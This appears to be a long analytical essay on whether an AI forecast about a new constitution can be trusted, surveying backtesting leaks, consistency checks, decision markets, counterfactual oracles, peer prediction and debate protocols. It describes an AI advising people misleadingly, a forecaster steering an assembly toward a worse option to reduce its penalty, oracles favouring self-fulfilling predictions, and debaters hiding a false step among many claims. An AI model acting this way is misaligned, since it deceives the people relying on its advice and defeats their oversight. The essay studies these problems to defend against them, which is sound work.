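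Leaks are a problem even over a few months. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* reported that its system was 87.7% accurate on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the human crowd. In the discussion at *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one critic asked how the developers had dealt with contamination and offered to bet that the system would do worse on future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and outside research, also casts doubt on the result, reporting that the system beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, and that an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

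Leaks can enter through the model or its search results. A developer may be wrong about when the training data stop. A search engine may date an article to March even though an editor added the outcome in June. Asking a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. The review cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know.

Even a small leak of answers can decide a close comparison between forecasters. The review also covers AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, narrowly beating the superforecasters' median of 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Learning the answers to about 3% of the questions would lower a score from 0.111 to 0.108, if those questions were of average difficulty.

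The choice of questions can distort the scores even without a leak. Suppose someone in 2024 writes 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?", and each event has a 30% chance. By 2026, five of the events have happened. The other 95 questions are still open, so a test on resolved questions includes only the five whose answer is yes. A forecaster who said 99% each time gets an almost perfect score, while one who gave the correct 30% gets 0.49. Questions written after the events have a similar problem. Hardly anyone would think to ask whether a particular small bank failed in 2023 unless it had failed or nearly failed.

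Shulman points out that there has been only one history, a limit that better dating and better questions would not remove. Developers can test forecasts about the careers of a million workers as largely separate cases, but they cannot do this with recessions, because economies are connected. Training a model on the outcome of the 2008 crisis also teaches it something about unemployment in 2009, so a question about that unemployment is no longer a clean test.

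The effect on the size of a record can be large. If the errors on n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, the average error is only as reliable as it would be with this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.05 between questions, a record of 1,000 questions provides about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. A record on national institutions may therefore provide much less evidence than the number of questions suggests.

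### Slow answers and missing ones

Most of these difficulties concern claims that somebody could eventually score, but some claims will never resolve. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets on such questions have to refund everyone's money when the condition fails. The assembly's vote will decide which of the system's claims about the constitution can resolve.

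| Claim | If the assembly adopts the draft | If it keeps the old constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Under the draft, the country will be richer in sixty years than it is now | Resolves in sixty years | Never resolves |
| Under the old constitution, the country will be richer in sixty years than it is now | Never resolves | Resolves in sixty years |
| In sixty years, the country would be richer under the draft than under the old constitution | Never resolves | Never resolves |

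The assembly most needs the claim in the last row, but that claim is subject to Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and neither backtesting nor waiting helps with that.

A record on conditional forecasts also builds slowly. If each condition has a 1% chance of coming true, a system must make about 10,000 forecasts to get 100 scores. It is scored only on reforms that some government was willing to adopt, which are probably more familiar and less drastic than the draft.

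A good score on conditional forecasts does not show that a system understands causes. In the earlier election example, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by giving the conditional probabilities of an attack, 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush. A forecaster who gives the causal answer, 2/7 in both cases, gets a worse expected score.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when they tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers are now also testing causal forecasts using Freeciv, a version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like, which lets them compare outcomes with and without the change. This could show whether a system can tell a cause from a correlation, though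 in a world far simpler than the assembly's.

### What has to carry over

A system's record on questions that people can check supports belief in its claim about a distant question only if two conditions hold. First, whatever makes its judgements accurate on the checkable questions must also make them accurate on the distant one. Second, the system must report its judgement on the distant question as honestly as it does on the others, even though nobody could catch it misreporting.

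The record alone cannot establish either of them. Two systems could give identical answers to every scored question and opposite answers about the constitution. Their records would be the same, just as the two models in the previous section fitted the same data, and more questions of the same kind would not tell the systems apart. Other evidence is needed to show whether ability carries over in practice, for people or for AI systems.

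Shulman calls people's ability to trust that an AI system is honest a potentially "absolutely critical linchpin". Finnveden proposes using medium-range questions to test whether AI advice could mislead people. One group would make the advice as subtly misleading as it could, and other people would use it to make forecasts. If they believed terrible forecasts, he would assume that an AI system with hidden aims could mislead people about distant outcomes too. A good result would reassure the assembly less, because people learning to spot bad advice about next year can find out when they were wrong, which they can't do for distant outcomes.

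Shulman also suggests that rival parties train their own systems to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what each system treats as true. If political opponents' systems gave the same answer about the constitution, the assembly could more easily rule out that one developer had slanted the answer. But all the systems would have learned from the same history, so they could share a mistake, and their agreement would make that mistake more convincing.

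## The case for consistency tests and well-designed rewards

The assembly cannot score a sixty-year prediction before it votes, but it can ask the system a thousand related questions in an afternoon and look for answers that could not all be true. The system's developers could also change the reward that shapes its behaviour in training, so that honest answers receive the highest reward even where checking is rare or impossible.

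### Answers that cannot all be true

Suppose the assembly asks three questions in separate sessions. The system gives a 50% chance that the country adopts the draft, a 60% chance that the country will be richer in sixty years if it does, and a 20% chance that both happen. At least one answer must be wrong, because the first two imply that the third should be 50% × 60% = 30%.

A bettor who could trade at these prices would profit whatever happened. She buys a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if A and B both happen. She sells a ticket on B given A for 60 cents. That ticket pays $1 if both happen, pays nothing if A happens without B, and is refunded if A never happens. She also sells a ticket for 30 cents that pays 60 cents if A happens.

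| Her gain in cents | A and B | A without B | No A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A and B" | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sells "B given A" | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Sells "A" | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general test. The tester looks for questions x₁, x₂, … with a relation R that people can verify, such as one question being the opposite of another. The correct answers must then stand in some relation S, whatever they are. A model f is consistent if:

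R(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A violation proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

The best chess programs play so well that people cannot grade their judgement of a single position, but people can check whether that judgement is consistent. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. When researchers did this to 200,000 such positions, the evaluations from a leading program, Leela Chess Zero, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. A deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A program with an excellent record can therefore still make individual mistakes that a beginner would recognise.

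The same tests found far more failures in language models' forecasts. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. On the negation test, for example, a violation is strong if the chances of an event and its opposite add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Test | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
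| The same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, P(A given B) P(B) = P(B given A) P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are old now, and GPT-4 already did much better than its predecessor on everything except Bayes' rule, so the failure rates are of less lasting interest than what happened when the experimenters tried to reduce them. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. A developer who trains a system to pass certain tests may therefore learn little about how it would do on others.

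### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A consistency test would be much more useful to the assembly if passing it were a sign of accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined this using ten rules of probability. Three of them are:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is no greater than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1.
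- Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

To put all ten on one scale, they calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning. If prices never moved, she could repeat her bets for ever and win without limit, so they imagine a market maker who shifts the prices against her as she trades. For an event to which the forecaster gives probability p, and its opposite, to which the forecaster gives probability n, her guaranteed profit is:

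V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

With p = 0.5 and n = 0.6, this comes to about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failure. The three answers about the draft would also fail, with a profit of about 0.0135.

They took 242 questions from two forecasting platforms and another 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They built sets of logically related questions from these and put each question separately to forecasters based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models. They compared each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

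| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The result for conditional probability is impressive because anyone can compute the violations on the day of the forecast. The conditional probability rule is also the closest to the assembly's problem. The other rules are less dependable, and on the news questions the forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate.

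Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, errors on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. So the conditional rule seems to measure something beyond general ability, though it is hard to be sure with so few forecasters.

They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the prices that the bettor's trades would have produced. The new answers broke the targeted rule less often, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Consistency in the first experiment was therefore probably a by-product of good forecasting. If developers reward consistency directly, they may get forecasters that are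 consistent but not accurate.

The evidence is weaker still for reworded questions. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave eight language models four versions of each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. They concluded that consistency and accuracy did not appear to be correlated. That may be slightly too strong, since the consistency measure that best matched human judgement had a correlation of 0.11 with one measure of accuracy and 0.44 with another. But the general finding makes sense for these questions, because a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it however the question is worded.

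### Changing a premise and changing it back

The tests so far compare forecasts. Lin and colleagues instead test whether a model can reason about a changed premise. The model answers a question, answers it again after changing the premise, and answers a third time after undoing the change. The researchers then compare the first and third answers. They don't need to know the correct answer to the altered question, so the test can use any change that someone can describe and undo.

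The experiments used small open models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and short computer programs. On school mathematics, most models gave more correct answers than consistent ones, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorised solutions. On the programs, consistent answers generally outnumbered correct ones. Lin and colleagues also used the test as a filter, retrying until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. Filtering improved results for most models on school problems with altered premises. On altered programs, it helped the Llama models and hurt the others.

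For the constitution, the system would predict the country's future under the old constitution, then under the draft, then under the old one again. The assembly cares most about the middle answer, but the test doesn't compare that answer with anything. Lin and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to return to its first answer unless the middle step was sound. That is plausible for arithmetic, where each step uses the result of the last. But a system could say anything about the draft and still repeat what it had said about the old constitution. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in training, where a model can learn that it gets a reward whenever the two answers match. Stopping training early helped, and putting each question in a separate session would make copying harder.

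A related approach is to check whether a prediction fits its own premises. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of data such as traffic volume under imagined events. The score depends on how well a forecast fits both the past data and the description of the event. The assembly could similarly check whether the predicted society fits the country's history and the text of the draft. This would expose a prediction that failed to account for the twelve-year limit on laws, but many different futures would fit equally well.

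### A coherent set of false answers

A system can pass all of these tests and still be wrong in every prediction. Suppose it is certain that under the draft the country will be richer, regional divisions will shrink and new forms of association will flourish. If it also assigns a probability of 100% to every combination of these claims and 0% to their opposites, it satisfies all ten rules. But every claim is false if the country would in fact break apart in a civil war and stay poor.

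A coherent forecast can be entirely wrong. Any assignment of probabilities to complete descriptions of the future obeys the rules, including one that gives 100% to a description that is wrong in every detail. Ten logically unconnected yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all of them coherent but only one entirely true. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules on negation and rewording, so a forecaster can pass several tests without having an opinion.

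Nor do the rules separate causes from correlations, since the misleading conditional probabilities in the election example are perfectly consistent.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might also expose lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This works when police question human suspects in separate rooms, because the suspects have to agree on a false story beforehand. But copies of one AI system might each work out the same false story without communicating.

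Consistency tests do work on forecasts about the constitution, and the assembly could run them before the vote. If the system's answers about the draft contradict one another, the assembly has a good reason to distrust them. If they don't, the assembly has ruled out some kinds of carelessness. It may also have learned a little about the system's skill, if the correlation between skill and consistency on conditional probabilities holds at sixty years. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 tests on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over a few years.

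### Rewarding advice that decides the action

Tests of this kind also assume that the forecast does not affect what happens. Advice usually does, so rewarding accuracy can backfire. In a decision market, such as Hanson's futarchy, the decision-maker uses forecasts for each option to choose between them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that simply picking the option with the best forecast does not always reward honesty, whatever scoring formula the decision-maker uses.

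Suppose a forecaster thinks that the country has a 50% chance of prospering under the draft constitution and a 10% chance under the old one. The assembly will choose the constitution she rates higher, and it can score only her forecast for that one, because the other is never tried. If she is honest, the assembly adopts the draft and she expects a Brier penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she claims that the draft has only a 5% chance, the assembly keeps the old constitution and never scores her lie, and her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She does better by steering the country to the worse constitution, because its failure is easier to predict.

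The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits the result to Chen and colleagues (2014). Let φₖ be the chance that the assembly chooses option k, pₖ the forecast for it, oₖ the outcome and S the penalty. The forecaster's expected penalty is:

Σ φₖ × E[S(pₖ, oₖ)] / φₖ = Σ E[S(pₖ, oₖ)]

Her forecasts influence φₖ, but φₖ cancels out of her expected penalty, so she can't lower that penalty by steering the assembly's choice. Her expected penalty is the same as if the assembly could try every option and score all her forecasts, and she minimises it by forecasting each option honestly.

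Suppose the assembly follows the better forecast 99% of the time. An honest forecaster now expects a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If she claims 5% for the draft, the assembly still has a 1% chance of adopting it, and her penalty in that case is multiplied by 100. Her expected penalty on the draft rises to 0.25 + (0.05 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.45, for a total of about 0.54.

The assembly would have to keep its promise to adopt whichever constitution the lottery picked, even one that every forecaster expected to fail. A forecaster who doubted this would have no reason to be honest. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes the lottery as an obstacle even for construction projects and loans. Reducing the chance of this to one in 10,000 makes the promise easier to accept, but it also makes the penalty for the rare option 10,000 times as large, so almost everything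 the forecaster stands to lose depends on an event that will probably never happen.

An alternative is to pay the adviser according to how well things go, for instance with a share of national income. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, a reward can elicit honest reports only of the recommended action's expected value. A system rewarded this way would have reason to recommend the constitution it thought best, but no particular reason to be honest about the one it rejected, so the assembly would not learn how large the difference was. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other approaches, including scoring forecasts of an outcome that is settled before the decision and scoring several forecasters relative to one another.

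Decision markets could in principle elicit honest forecasts about the constitution, but somebody has to run the lottery and then wait sixty years to compute a score. They are better suited to small, recurring decisions, such as which of two training courses to offer job-seekers, where a developer can collect thousands of scores in a reasonable time.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome when no one uses it to choose between options. If a trusted adviser announces that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank may fail only because of the announcement. An AI system rewarded for accuracy might learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts like this one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers instead want warnings that lead them to prevent those dangers. A reward for accuracy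 would count a successful warning as an error, because the predicted danger did not occur.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. With some small probability, an event E occurs in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with no reward and then read the answer. If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 when E occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

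R = I × S(F, o)

Here a higher S is better. The oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, which cannot influence the world, so it does best by reporting E(F | E), the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. In the causal terms of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the world in which people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

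Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction, an ordinary oracle could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, because publishing the prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8.

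The readers therefore get an honest answer about a world in which they never saw it. That is useful for warnings, but if the assembly simply asks how rich the country will be in sixty years, the oracle will describe what happens when the assembly votes without advice, and the assembly may then keep the old constitution. To learn about the draft, the assembly must commit to adopting it whenever the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The automatic scorer also needs a measurable quantity, so it could score predictions about average income but not about forms of association that have no name today.

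*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides the answer only inside the world model the system uses for planning. The assembly then doesn't have to hold a real lottery, but the prediction is only as good as that model. Both versions remove one motive for a misleading answer, but neither provides evidence about what the draft would do.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

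Decision markets and counterfactual oracles need an outcome to score answers against. Peer prediction instead scores each person's answer by comparing it with someone else's. Paying people only for agreeing does not work, because each will say what she expects the others to say. Peer prediction relies on the idea that what a person has seen should change what she expects others to have seen.

Suppose two historians search separate archives to judge whether an old land reform made a region richer. Each starts out thinking a yes is 50% likely, and each archive points to the right answer 80% of the time. If the first historian's archive points to yes, the other's will too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The scheme treats her "yes" as a 68% forecast that the other historian will say yes, treats a "no" as a 32% forecast, and applies the Brier score. If the other historian is honest,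 the first historian's expected penalty is 0.22 for a truthful "yes" and 0.35 for a false "no".

But if both historians say yes without opening the archives, each gets a penalty of only (1 − 0.68)² ≈ 0.10, so they do better by ignoring the evidence than by reporting it. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium, and much of the later work on peer prediction is about making it less attractive.

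Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do this with a market that settles on its own final forecast. Respondents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with some fixed probability. If the forecast before hers was q₀, hers is q and the final one is r, a respondent receives:

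r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Respondents who repeat the previous forecast get nothing, because ln 1 = 0. The last few respondents receive a flat fee instead, since they could sway the final forecast, which would otherwise determine their pay.

The final forecast stands in for the truth because the last respondent knows everything the earlier forecasts revealed and has evidence of her own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that respondents are fully rational, that they start from the same prior beliefs, and that their pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the true answer.

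Evidence from a common source violates the last assumption. Suppose ten AI systems have all learned from the same history book, which favours the draft and is right 80% of the time, so it supports odds of 4 to 1. If each system treats the others' forecasts as new evidence, the odds grow to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If the book is wrong, a respondent who notices and reports an honest forecast also loses under the market's scoring. When the final forecast is 80%, moving the forecast from 50% to 20% loses 0.64, while moving it from 50% to 80% gains 0.19.

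There is little practical experience to set against this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific results would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. Because the repeat studies took so long, its organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the outcomes, so the market's success does not show that people forecast well when they know that no outcome will ever settle their bets. The review compares a market where traders know this from the start to a bubble without fundamental value.

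A self-resolving market could pay respondents before the assembly votes. It could even handle the claim that the country would be richer under the draft constitution than under the old one, which waiting can never settle. But the market can only pool what respondents already know, and none of them has seen the draft in operation.

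## The case for checking the argument through debate

Well-designed rewards might get the system to say what it believes about the draft, but the assembly would still not know whether its reasons were good. The full argument for a sixty-year prediction might run to thousands of pages, and much of it would be too difficult for the members. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a way to check such an argument without reading all of it. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A judge who could not have answered the original question may still be able to settle the one step the systems end up disagreeing about.

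"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion has played a good move, but if a second champion plays the game out against the first, the beginner can count the score at the end.

### Down to one disputed step

Suppose the assembly asks whether the country would be richer in sixty years under the draft than it is now. One system, Alice, says yes, and the other, Bob, says no. Alice argues that expiring laws would remove rules that protect established firms, that the citizens' panels would renew the laws investors rely on, and that the extra investment would raise incomes.

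Bob attacks the second reason. He says an overworked panel would sometimes let contract law lapse by accident, so lenders would charge more whenever the twelve-year date came near. Alice replies that this cannot happen, because Article 9 of the draft keeps every law in force until the panel has voted on it. Bob says Article 9 applies only to criminal law. The assembly checks the draft, finds that Article 9 applies to all laws, and declares Alice the winner.

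The members have read one sentence and needed no economics to understand it. For everything else they rely on Bob's wish to win. If Alice's claim about investment had been easier to refute, he would presumably have attacked it instead, so his choice is some evidence that her other reasons are sound. A debater who switches to another line of argument loses, so the debate stays on one.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into parts that each take a manageable time. In a debate, the AI systems split the task instead, and the judge sees only the part they still dispute.

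The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as a hypothesis to test by experiment. The rules at least do not force anyone to lie, since Bob may also answer yes if he thinks yes is right.

### What the complexity result promises

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A computer can solve a problem in the class P in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku, though finding the solution may take far longer. PSPACE includes both P and NP, and consists of the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

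Irving and colleagues imagine a judge H who can do only polynomial-time calculations. Alone, this judge can answer questions in P. With one adviser who proposes solutions, the judge can handle NP. With two debaters who play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can handle everything in PSPACE. The answer to a question q is yes if:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can make a first statement x₀ and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that the judge ends up agreeing with her.

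A short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose a program simulates the country one day at a time for sixty years, which takes about 21,900 steps. Alice describes the country on the last day and at the halfway point. If her description of the last day is wrong, one of the halves must contain an error, and Bob says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after at most 15 divisions they disagree about a single day. The judge runs the program for that day alone. Doubling the length of the simulation adds one more division.

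The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that Bob always knows which half is wrong. The halving method also assumes that chance plays no part. Suppose a good harvest has a 50% chance each year. No single good harvest would look suspicious, but Alice could describe sixty in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a billion billion. Bob couldn't point to a false step. He could describe a different history that is just as plausible, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a fair description. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open. The assembly also has a more basic problem, because nobody has a program that correctly computes a country's next day from the last.

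### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on human debates about physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, debaters used to change the meaning of their words partway through, so the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of a debater that had not seen the rest of the argument. In the human debates, a teammate stood in for the copy. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

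Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but her opponent would have to find a factor to know which.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice chooses a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition fails. She can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can only guess which one.

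A judge cannot reject all long arguments of this kind, because an honest Alice may also need hundreds of steps, an error in any of which could ruin her case. A dishonest Bob can then insist that one of them must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive several of them. In the assembly's debate, Bob might know that grand predictions about new constitutions usually fail but be unable to say which of Alice's 300 claims about investors, panels and regions is false.

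### Estimating where the error is

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras object that the original framework expects the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. Their own protocol lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own version is short.

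*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and a person judges the last one. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was, but she gets it only if she named the right direction.

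Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so her conclusion does not follow. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, his estimates there will typically be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an error she cannot find.

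The difficulty now falls on an honest Alice. Bob can cast a little doubt on each of her ten true claims, and if her conclusion needs all ten, a little doubt about each is enough to sink it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. Suppose each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are arranged:

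P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Errors must affect a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) to overturn the majority. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all 20 of its claims, ρ is 20, because picking one claim at random to be false gives each a 5% chance of error and always changes the conclusion.

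If her argument is stable and made of claims she can answer, an honest Alice expects a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the argument. For ρ = 4 and three levels this is 1/256, so the scoring has to pick up small differences. A dishonest Alice can expect a reward not much above zero, even with an unstable argument, as long as Bob has somewhat more computing power than she does. The computing power Bob needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per level, so Alice can use only a few claims per level. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this.

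Instability therefore makes debate less useful but not less safe, because the judge will reject some good arguments but should not accept bad ones. The assembly can reasonably accept this because it can keep its current constitution, provided that doing so is not dangerous.

### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees with simpler rules. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can then win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. He does not need to know which claim is false.

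Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If most of the papers do not support the claim, at least 17 of her 66 do not, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that the argument is too fragile and she loses.

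Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. At each level, Bob picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels he catches a false answer with probability at least:

1/ρᵈ

For ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has only a 1 in 64 chance of catching the error, but the judge can repeat the debate. After 200 repetitions, the chance of catching the error at least once is about 96%. That takes 200 human judgements, while checking every paper in a three-level argument with 99 branches at each level would take about 970,000.

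In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's, and the guarantee held only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for every individual question. The guarantee for each question matters to an assembly asking about one constitution, because a protocol that performs well on average could still fail on that one.

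They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Any such protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρᵈ. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its claims, each of those needs 20 more, and each of those needs another 20, then ρᵈ is 8,000, and debate saves almost nothing over checking every claim.

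### When the last step is a claim about a war

All these protocols end with a claim a person can judge. Alice and Bob reached one because their dispute depended on the text of Article 9. Bob could instead have argued that sixty years is long enough for a war, and that a general would suspend the citizens' panels and never restore them. Alice says the panels would survive.

The debaters can break this down further. The assembly can check whether the draft lets anyone suspend the panels, and it can look up what happened to parliaments in earlier wars. But eventually the debaters will disagree about whether officers would obey a panel of ordinary citizens with the enemy near the capital. Nobody has seen such a panel in such a war. Irving and colleagues say that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and the assembly likewise has no way to find out whether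 the officers would obey.

Because of model dependence, Alice and Bob can disagree without either having made a mistake for the other to find. Both can describe the evidence accurately and calculate correctly, but rely on different models. They will end up disputing which model holds so far from the data, and the assembly will know no more about that than it did before the debate.

Debate could still help with other parts of the prediction. If Alice cites countries that prospered after similar reforms, Bob can point out that those countries were already rich, which the members might have missed. He can also argue that the evidence does not settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, which would probably be the right result for the war claim. But they warn that debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance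 always wins. People can count how often debaters plead ignorance, but may not notice when a debater should have done so and did not.

### A chain of 20 judgements

The judge's own mistakes matter as well. Suppose Alice's case is a chain of 20 claims, all of which must hold, and the assembly judges each claim correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it would judge the whole chain correctly is:

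0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To raise this to 95%, it would have to be right about each claim 99.7% of the time.

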